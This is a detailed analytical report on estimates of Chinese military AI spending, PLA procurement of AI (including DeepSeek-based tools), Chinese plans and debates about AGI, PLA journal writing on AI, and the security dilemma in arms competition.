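All three studies define AI broadly. Fedasiuk and colleagues included off-the-shelf drones and automatic weather monitoring. McFaul and colleagues left out medical systems but included anything that "may involve" AI, along with hardware that could run it and work on collecting or labelling data. Their title keywords include "server", "simulation" and "data", so an order for servers counts if the language model classifies them as hardware that might run AI software. A strict definition would lower the totals,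 perhaps by a lot, as it did for Chinese research grants, but nobody seems to have applied one to the PLA's notices.

The later study covers three times as many months and uses different keywords, so the rise from $49 million to $535.5 million does not measure growth in spending.

### How 343 contracts became $1.6 billion

The most widely quoted estimate of Chinese military spending on AI, $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, is based on the 343 AI contracts from 2020. The prices in the notices total only $49 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues produced the estimate by applying AI's share of the notices to the defence budget.

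China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year for which China published a detailed breakdown, about 41 per cent of the budget went on equipment. The same share of the 2021 budget would be about $86 billion, and 1.9 per cent of that is $1.6 billion.

This calculation assumes that AI's share of equipment spending equals its 1.9 per cent share of public contracts. But that share is based on the number of contracts, so a $1,300 alarm system counts as much as a combat drone. If the PLA's equipment contracts cost more on average than its AI contracts, AI's share of spending is below 1.9 per cent.

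The estimate also depends on which contracts are counted. The PLA's service branches, such as the army and navy, awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. State-owned arms companies and their subsidiaries awarded most of the rest. When an arms company buys a component, the PLA normally pays for it later in the price of the finished weapon, so these purchases are a poor guide to how the PLA divides its own budget. Of the service branches' contracts, 188, or 5 per cent, were for AI. Using 5 per cent in the same calculation gives $4.3 billion.

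| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Add up the prices in public AI notices from April to November 2020 | $49 million |
| Give contracts without a price the average price, and scale up to a full year | About $120 million a year |
| Take 1.9 per cent of the equipment budget | $1.6 billion a year |
| Take 5 per cent of the equipment budget | $4.3 billion a year |

The $1.6 billion estimate is about 13 times the full-year spending suggested by the public notices, and it could be too high or too low. Fedasiuk and colleagues call it a floor, reasonably pointing out that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and that much of the money for a new technology goes to research instead of finished products. But only the $49 million is strictly a floor, because the notices record at least that much.

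Fedasiuk and colleagues took the top of the range, $2.7 billion, from Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for military AI research in 2018, not from contracts. The range therefore combines an estimate of equipment purchases with a limit on research spending from an earlier year, which cannot serve as a limit on purchases. If both figures were right, the PLA's total spending on AI would be closer to their sum.

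The contracts better show what the PLA was buying in 2020. Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The largest contract with a published price was $3 million for a system to manage data from drones. The army spent about $900,000 on "drone swarm targets" and $275,000 on an intelligent packaging system for bullets.

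These categories are approximate. Fedasiuk and colleagues had an AI research assistant sort the contracts as a check, and its labels matched theirs in only half the cases. After they corrected some of their own labels, agreement rose to 62 per cent.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues wanted to know whether the PLA was buying AI from outside the traditional arms industry, as military-civil fusion is meant to encourage. They found 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024, and examined the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They sorted these repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

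| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Total of published prices | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |

Nontraditional vendors made up close to three-quarters of the repeat winners but received only about a quarter of the money. State-owned enterprises received more than 60 per cent. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won the most, with 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

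In the contracts that the PLA publishes, private companies make up most of the AI suppliers but do not receive most of the money, so commentators who say that these companies now supply most of China's military AI are only partly right.

The label "nontraditional vendor" also covers companies with close ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies report about themselves, and they think many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden links to the state.

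Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, shows how strong such links can be. Its founder had been deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute, where he helped design fighter jets. The governments of Fujian province and the Guangxi region invested heavily in the company. Tengden later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

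Local governments invested in Tengden, a company not reported to be state-owned, and the PLA then put its TB-001 drone into service. McFaul and colleagues call the TB-001 one of the first known cases in which a company that is not state-owned supplied the PLA with a complete military system. The robotics industry has no published case as clear. But Tengden is a poor guide to civilian companies in general, because a designer of military aircraft founded it and its main military product is a combat drone.

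Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017. That timing fits both the expansion of military-civil fusion under Xi Jinping and the boom in Chinese technology companies, so the dates cannot show that the policy created these suppliers.

McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts on which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. This suggests real competition in an industry that used to reserve most work for state companies. The evidence is incomplete, however, because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids. If small companies often submit bids that don't reach the top three, their true success rate is lower.

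Civilian universities also win contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven. East China Normal University, which an Australian database of Chinese universities rates as a low security risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. A university's civilian reputation is not a reliable sign that it does no military work. But one laboratory's contract is weak evidence of the purpose of research grants to the rest of the university.

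### What the PLA asks for

Tenders give more detail than award notices because buyers have to explain what they want. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to translate more than 9,000 tenders, then read a large subset. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. They did not count the requests by type because many tenders were vague or covered several tasks. Their descriptions of what the PLA emphasises are therefore based on their judgement as readers and can't be checked against counts.

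#### Decision support

Many tenders are for decision-support systems, which gather information and help commanders choose what to do. Some would use news, social media and business data to predict social unrest or political tension abroad. Others would help direct forces in battle. One tender describes a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Other armed forces, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, are also building such systems. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is further motivated by doubts about its own officers' judgement, which it hopes software can compensate for. They warn that relying too heavily on the software could cause a dangerous misreading of a crisis.

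#### Sensing at sea and in space

The PLA repeatedly sought technology for finding submarines. It asked for AI to recognise underwater objects from sonar, build three-dimensional images of small ones and help torpedoes home in on their targets. It also wanted forecasts of underwater temperature, which affects sonar. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan, so these requests fit a known Chinese weakness.

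Ocean forecasts also help with fishing, navigation and research. Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable for submarine detection, but a navy also needs to know about waves and fog just to sail safely.

The space requests are the hardest to interpret. The PLA asked for algorithms to determine a satellite's orbit and orientation and to detect changes in its orbit. These could help it attack satellites or just track them. The Chinese word translated as "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" may be an ordinary orbital calculation with no AI. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge both problems and included doubtful cases.

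#### Deepfakes and propaganda

The PLA was surprisingly open about wanting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. One tender is for a system to collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Operators could search the library and put faces from it into other videos. Another tender is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, and a third is for such equipment combined with translation loudspeakers and drones that broadcast messages.

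The PLA also wants to detect deepfakes, and one tender specifies four detection models and three sets of test data. The tenders for making deepfakes are still good evidence that it intends to deceive, because a military that wanted only to defend itself against deepfakes would have little need for portable equipment to produce them.

#### Routine purchases and short deadlines

Much of the rest is for ordinary uses, such as facial recognition at the gates of bases, machine translation of English and Ukrainian, weather forecasts, and software that checks phones for signs of gambling. In one security tender, the PLA sought more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. A count of AI-related tenders includes these as well as tenders for weapon guidance, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI the PLA wants for combat.

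Most of the tenders have fairly small budgets, and many give the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out prototypes quickly and expects some to fail. A short deadline could also mean that a unit wants an existing product with minor changes. Many tenders require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the newest start-ups and is odd if the PLA is looking for new ideas.

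Comparing the more than 9,000 tenders with the 2,857 award notices from the same two years cannot show how much of what the PLA asked for it actually bought. The tender collection includes early announcements of intent as well as requests for bids, so one purchase may appear more than once. The PLA also need not publish every award.

### DeepSeek and other language models

More recent tenders often name language models, especially those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned the models, according to BusinessWorld. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

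Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers. A PLA unit can therefore hire a contractor to build a system around one without DeepSeek's help, and perhaps without its knowledge. A tender that names a DeepSeek model shows that the PLA benefits from the company's work, but not that the company chose to work for the PLA.

McFaul and Bresnick give examples from 2025. In August a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, write reports and analyse flight paths. Another tender is for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a practice network where soldiers rehearse attack and defence. DeepSeek also appears in a request for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

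McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models and deploying them for military tasks. But their examples are all requests, which prove only that PLA units want to use the models. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives cited similar records in November 2026. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, the records describe uses ranging from cyber training to writing medical notes. The article says the military is "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models in cyber exercises, but its evidence is that the military sought servers able to run them. It also quotes the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which appear in the Anhui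 tender. The committees may well have relied on the same tender, so their report and McFaul and Bresnick's article should not count as independent findings until their sources are compared.

Research papers are better evidence of use because their authors describe work they have done. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing describe using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military software code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely within military networks. This shows that military researchers built and tested this system, but not that troops depend on it.

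Patents are weaker evidence, since an inventor can patent a design without building it. Recorded Future (2025) found PLA patent applications for systems that use generative AI to write intelligence reports and process satellite images.

The PLA also asks for American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which US rules bar from export to China, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, and use them to argue for tighter export controls. They cannot tell how many of the chips the PLA received.

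### What the notices leave out

The most obvious gap is secret purchases. In CSET's 2020 collection, about a quarter of the 66,207 notices were classified as confidential or secret. Researchers could see that these notices existed, but not the details needed to identify AI contracts reliably. The PLA presumably makes other purchases without publishing any notice.

Probasco and colleagues also found no major weapons in their tenders, though the PLA clearly has major weapons programmes. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* notes that the military parade in September 2025 featured autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. One such programme could cost more than all 2,090 contracts with published prices combined.

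Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes tenders largely to reach companies that have not worked with it before. It has less need to advertise when it orders from a familiar state-owned supplier. The public record, including the high share of nontraditional vendors that McFaul and colleagues found, therefore probably exaggerates the role of new suppliers. But a company that does well on a public contract can get access to private, invitation-only ones, so a small published contract may lead to much more business.

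The number of AI-related award notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent). The PLA may have bought more AI, or it may have published more of what it bought.

Outsiders also find it hard to check the work on tenders. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual tenders because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. For now, readers have to trust the paper's translations and choice of examples. The 2020 study is easier to check because CSET released the data on the contract awards.

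The $535.5 million from 2023 and 2024 is a minimum, because it leaves out the 767 notices without a price, all secret purchases, the largest weapons programmes and the work that PLA laboratories do themselves. But McFaul and colleagues include servers and data processing in their definition of AI, so the PLA may have spent less than $535.5 million on AI in a narrower sense.

### Comparisons with the US military AI budget

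According to CSET's summary of their study, Fedasiuk and colleagues judged the Chinese military's spending on AI to be "roughly equivalent" to that of the US military. CSET also links to a South China Morning Post article with the note that the Chinese military "could be investing more".

Whether China outspends the United States on military AI depends on which American spending is counted. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. According to budget analyses they cite, the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. By these estimates, China is ahead if only the Pentagon's AI spending is counted, but the United States is probably ahead if both categories are included, for a total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion.

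The combined figure is the better one to compare with China's, because more than a third of the Chinese AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. On that figure the United States appears to spend more, but the Chinese estimate is too uncertain to be sure. Assuming 5 per cent of the Chinese equipment budget instead of 1.9 per cent would make the two countries' estimated spending similar again.

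A comparison with the latest American budget would be more misleading. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics for fiscal year 2027, about 200 times the yearly average of the contract prices that McFaul and colleagues found. But the American figure is a request that Congress may not grant, and it covers large weapons programmes, whereas the Chinese figure covers small, unclassified contracts. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each government publishes.

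The older estimate of $1.6 billion would introduce a different error, because it is based on contracts from 2020 and both countries have increased their efforts since then. The published results for 2023 and 2024 are not enough to update it, because McFaul and colleagues say only that AI-related notices were a small fraction of all PLA procurement notices in those years, without giving the percentage. Even with a new percentage, the calculation would have the same faults as the original.

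Many goods are cheaper and many salaries lower in China, so converting yuan to dollars can understate what the money buys. General price comparisons don't account for the particular costs of military equipment. The price gap is probably small for imported chips and large for software engineers.

A sound comparison would apply one definition of AI to the same kind of document in China and the United States, such as unclassified contract awards. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest American count covers federal AI contracts, including those from civilian agencies, and does not use CSET's keywords.

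## What plans, speeches and military writings show about intent

Contracts and tenders show what PLA units want to buy, but not why China's leaders fund AI or what they hope to do with it. To find out, analysts read plans, speeches and military journals. Some of these texts are better evidence than others. Officials across the country have to act on a national plan, so its drafters have a reason to mean what they write. Officials risk little by reassuring foreigners, and an article in a military journal may represent only its author's opinion.

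The published texts suggest that Beijing wants AI mainly to grow the economy and reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and that it also wants its armed forces to use AI in combat. They contain little sign that the leadership is racing to build AGI, although several Chinese companies openly pursue it.

### Three national plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a long-term plan for AI. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *China’s got a huge artificial intelligence plan*, the State Council called AI "the new focus of international competition" and told the country to "take the initiative". The plan's best-known targets were economic, including an AI industry with an annual output of more than ¥400 billion ($59 billion) by 2025.

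The plan also covered defence. fx361's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, an analysis from the time, notes that the State Council endorsed military-civil fusion so that the armed forces could quickly use advances in AI. The research priorities included swarm intelligence, automated decision-making and autonomous unmanned systems, all of which could have military uses.

In August 2025, the State Council set out the AI Plus initiative to spread AI through the economy and public services. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), its instruction to provinces and ministries, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The main dated targets are for adoption. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and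 above 90 per cent by 2030. It also encourages farm robots, virtual teachers and AI companionship for people who need comfort or care.

The six fields do not include defence. Their closest reference to it is a phrase about using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", which appears in a passage on workplace safety, disaster relief and policing.

The third document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved on 12 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes it as a framework for the country's other economic, industrial and trade policies. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, shows how the government treats the three aims.

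The government restates the AI Plus programme for the economy and extends it to areas such as power grids and drug research. To become more self-reliant, it promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies, and calls for an "independent, controllable" system of computing hardware and software.

Two of the 62 chapters deal with the armed forces. The government promises in them to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces". It also wants to ease the military's adoption of civilian "frontier science and technology achievements", align military and civilian standards, and ensure that major infrastructure meets defence needs. The translated chapter on civilian and military cooperation describes the policy of "military-civil fusion" without using the phrase. This is good evidence that Beijing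 intends civilian technology to benefit the PLA, but not that civilian technology often does so.

#### Disagreement about the five-year plan

Commentators disagree about how much importance the plan gives to AI. Shortly before its adoption, Arcesati's MERICS commentary *China's next five-year bet on AI* said that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and would bet heavily on it. Afterwards, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

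The plan supports both readings. AI appears throughout it, in chapters on schools, hospitals and factories as well as research. But the list of frontier sciences also includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain science and space exploration, and the chapters on AI contain no deadline for reaching any level of machine intelligence.

MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and quantum technology. In the translated plan, the equivalent phrase applies to a list that includes chips and software but not AI or quantum technology, which appear in the next section with milder wording. The report is not far wrong, since advanced AI depends on chips, but the list seems to reflect a fear of losing foreign suppliers more than a rush towards a particular kind of AI.

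### The case that China is not racing to AGI

Many American arguments, including one from a congressional commission, start from the claim that China is racing to AGI. If it were, its leaders would probably believe that AGI is possible within years and concentrate money and chips on building it first.

Chinese leaders mostly talk about subjects other than a military AI race. RAND found in 2025 that discussion of AI was less abstract in Beijing than in Washington and focused on industrial uses. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met to discuss AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

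Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that it was unclear whether they wanted it. They also saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

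In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic looked at what officials did after leaders spoke. China's industry ministry invited research proposals on AGI, but the projects it described were to build data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, about 1 per cent of the size of the largest American clusters. The ministry also grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

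Regulators have also delayed AI products. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public. A government in a desperate hurry would probably have approved it sooner, though delaying a chatbot's release need not delay research.

A large weakness of this evidence is that a government that wanted AGI but could not get the chips might behave much like one that did not want it. Brookings attributes China's focus on efficiency and applications partly to American export controls and smaller budgets, which make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power.

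The Skeptic answered that China had enough chips to try. By one estimate it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among many smaller data centres and often idle. This is fair evidence about priorities but weaker evidence of what leaders believe, because local governments and companies decided where many of those chips went.

### The case that it is, or may be

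The leaders of several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as the company's "ultimate goal" when it committed ¥380 billion ($52.4 billion) to computing over three years, more than its capital spending in the previous decade.

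These are statements by companies, and Wu gave a commercial reason. He noted that wages make up about half of world economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon alone spent in 2024.

However, the division between companies and the state is not complete. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu, another AI start-up, in March 2025, and its founder has said that the company was doing research related to AGI and wanted to lead the world. The AGI goal may not be why the funds invested, since they also look for financial returns and growth in local industry.

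#### AGI in official documents

Official texts also use a term that can mean AGI. In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or as "general-purpose AI", which could describe any system that does many different tasks. A few months later, an opinion article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the term by contrasting general-purpose with specialised AI.

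The same ambiguity affects the new five-year plan, in which the government promises "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". On balance, the wording suggests that officials want research into more general AI than exists today, as one line of work among many. The promise comes straight after a list of research topics such as AI agents and swarm intelligence, and exploring a pathway towards something implies that it doesn't exist yet, whereas general-purpose language models already do. Under brain science, the government also lists a plan to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". However, the sentence after the promise, in the translation, is about "general-purpose large language models" and models for particular industries, which favours the modest meaning.

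Provincial and city governments have been more direct about AGI. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives, some of which cover brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to language models. The applications they describe are mostly ordinary, such as healthcare and city management.

The Believer's best evidence of a race mentality near the top of China's leadership is a February 2025 People's Daily article by Gao Wen, who heads a state laboratory. Gao described a transition from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". He is an adviser who stands to gain from more AI funding, and his article is not a government decision. But he once briefed Xi on AI, and he was writing for a Chinese audience.

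#### Is official caution only for foreigners?

Ding's remark about unrestrained competition may be diplomacy. The Believer argued that Chinese officials avoid talk of a race because they don't want to alarm the United States. This is plausible, and a good reason to give the remark little weight on its own.

A secret priority on AGI would not explain the domestic documents. The State Council wrote the AI Plus instructions for its own provinces and ministries, which are supposed to carry them out. If Beijing secretly gave priority to AGI, it would be telling thousands of officials to work on farm robots and health assistants instead. The published documents can't rule out a secret programme alongside the public one, but they aren't evidence for it either.

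ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and named two developments that would change that assessment: a drastic concentration of resources and a change of tone in public statements. The five-year plan of March 2026 takes small steps toward both. Besides the line on general AI, the government promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably need. But a feasibility study is only an early step toward building a cluster, and such clusters would also serve ordinary AI products.

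Most of the evidence on either side dates from 2025 and early 2026, so it can't show whether Beijing's position changed in the second half of 2026. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported in July that Chinese researchers were using American models for defence work, but this is not evidence of a new official position on AGI.

### What the PLA wants from AI

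Chinese military planners describe modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization means linking them with computers and networks. The PLA has now begun the third stage, intelligentization. It follows from the first two because modern, connected weapons and sensors produce more information than people can handle. AI is supposed to sort the information, speed up decisions and run some of the weapons.

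*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. The most prominent subject was the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. If a drone photographs a ship, for example, someone has to identify the ship, pass on its position, choose a missile unit, approve the attack and find out whether it worked. PLA authors want AI to shorten each step and to combine information from aircraft, ships, satellites and ground forces. They also want groups of unmanned systems to work together.

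The PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, carried one or two articles a month on using AI in kill chains. One major general wrote of "instant kills". The other common subject was logistics, including managing supplies and getting them to the front faster.

China aims to match or overtake the United States militarily. Xi wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, which Wang and colleagues take to mean one that equals or exceeds American capabilities. A professor at a PLA university wrote of using AI to create a "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a retired official of China's top military body, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

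These statements suggest that the PLA is motivated partly by rivalry with the United States, which Wallace's definition of an arms race requires, but they are not evidence of how fast its AI spending is growing.

The new five-year plan makes the aim official policy until 2030. In the Janes article *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, Nishanth P sees AI, unmanned systems and networks as the plan's main military themes. It is less clear how the PLA would fight with them. Bresnick notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that definitions of the term remain deliberately vague.

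### Obstacles and risks in Chinese military journals

Bresnick tested a common assumption in American discussion, that the PLA is confident about military AI, by reading what Chinese defence experts write for one another. He searched a large Chinese database for articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022, used titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, and read the remaining 130 in full. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest had other authors or no stated affiliation.

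The experts expected a great deal from AI, but many thought the PLA was behind the US military. They doubted the PLA could keep its networks secure or its communications working in a major war. They also described problems with collecting and managing military data, making high-end sensors, setting common technical standards and testing new systems properly. Such problems could make an AI system useless in combat, for example if it was trained on poor data or cut off from its sensors.

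Many of the authors also feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. In a summary of a later article by Bresnick, CSET reports concern about rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

This evidence is valuable because the authors were writing for Chinese specialists and had little reason to mislead foreigners. Criticising the PLA can also damage a career in China, which makes the criticism more believable. But that risk also discourages open criticism, so Bresnick had to infer it. When an author recommended that China develop some technology, he counted this as a sign that the PLA was weak in it. Any military writer recommends improvements, so this method may find more weaknesses than the authors meant to admit. Many of the authors also had no access to secret programmes, and Bresnick does not claim that they influence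 policy.

The articles are also old by the standards of AI, since the period he covered ended a month after the release of ChatGPT. The later RAND review found some of the same obstacles but a very different attitude to risk.

| | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | 2020 to 2022 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Articles | 130, including 59 on obstacles | More than 100 |
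| Where they came from | A general academic database | 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA |
| Main obstacles | Data, sensors, communications, cyber security, standards and testing | Data, algorithms, commanders' knowledge of AI, new vulnerabilities |
| Escalation of wars | A concern of many authors | Little attention |

Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors worried about hidden "backdoors" in software and about commanders who see only information that confirms what they already believe. But the PLA authors paid little attention to escalation, AI systems acting outside human control or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

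The PLA may have become less cautious between the two periods, but the two reviews cannot show this because they covered different publications. Only a third of Bresnick's 59 articles had authors at PLA institutions, and some of the articles were specifically about ethics or strategic stability. Civilian academics may have supplied many of the warnings. Tighter censorship could also have discouraged later authors from voicing them. To find out, someone would have to search the same journals in both periods.

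Even then, a lack of published concern would not prove that commanders are unconcerned. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what the PLA does in practice. Both reviews do show that the PLA's writers regard military AI as important and unfinished. In an article for CEPA, Bresnick also questions whether the PLA has enough skilled staff and whether its centralised command would let officers make good use of AI advice.

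### The Pentagon's latest report

The US Defense Department reaches a similar view of the PLA's progress in its latest available annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), published on 23 December 2025. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the report describes continued Chinese investment during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. Pentagon analysts think China believes AI will bring the next revolution in warfare but is still developing the concepts and capabilities to fight that way. China is studying the war in Ukraine for ideas.

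They also concluded that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the best American language models in 2024, as DefenseScoop (2025) reports. This finding about civilian technology gives Congress evidence of what the PLA might be able to draw on, but not of what it has put into service.

The Pentagon can check public sources against secret intelligence, but readers of its report cannot see that intelligence. Despite its later date, the report covers events only up to the start of 2025, according to the Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026), so it misses most of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek.

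American politics also affects how the Pentagon presents China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that recent editions of the Pentagon's report emphasised the looming challenge of China's military build-up, while the latest highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. The PLA was still the world's fastest-growing military power. A change of tone between two editions is therefore poor evidence that Chinese intentions have changed.

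### Why AGI and military AI need separate evidence

A government can invest heavily in military AI without racing to AGI. Software that recognises a ship, steers a group of drones or predicts when an engine will fail does not have to be AGI, and nearly everything PLA authors want for their kill chains and supply depots is narrow software like this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write about AGI, so their work is not evidence that China's military ambitions are modest. They expect rivalry between the two countries to continue.

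A country's companies could also race to AGI for profit, as Alibaba's chief executive proposes, while its armed forces made little use of the results. A statement about AGI by DeepSeek's founder is not evidence of the PLA's intentions, nor does a general's article about kill chains indicate that Beijing wants AGI.

If Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI would decide future wars, the question of whether China is pursuing military AI would merge with the question of whether it is pursuing AGI. Gao Wen's article about strong AI and great power competition comes closest to that view, but he did not set out a military programme. China's record shows that the two pursuits can be separate, since Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, more than five years before the Politburo first used a term that might mean AGI.

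## How beliefs about a rival change the case for restraint

American officials have to choose a policy without being sure whether China's leaders are racing the United States in military AI. Better evidence about China would help them if the United States would prefer both sides to hold back and would race only for fear of being left behind, because its choice would then depend on what it believes about China. The evidence would not help if the United States does best by racing regardless of what China does.

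### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises.

One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that only Britain was in danger, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its fleet against them, but often forgot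 that their own navy already threatened German colonies and trade.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't realise they are in one. A government that sees its own weapons as purely defensive tends to assume that its rival sees them that way too. If the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is planning an attack. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said that any country that claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that logic, a Soviet complaint about NATO was evidence of Soviet plans for aggression.

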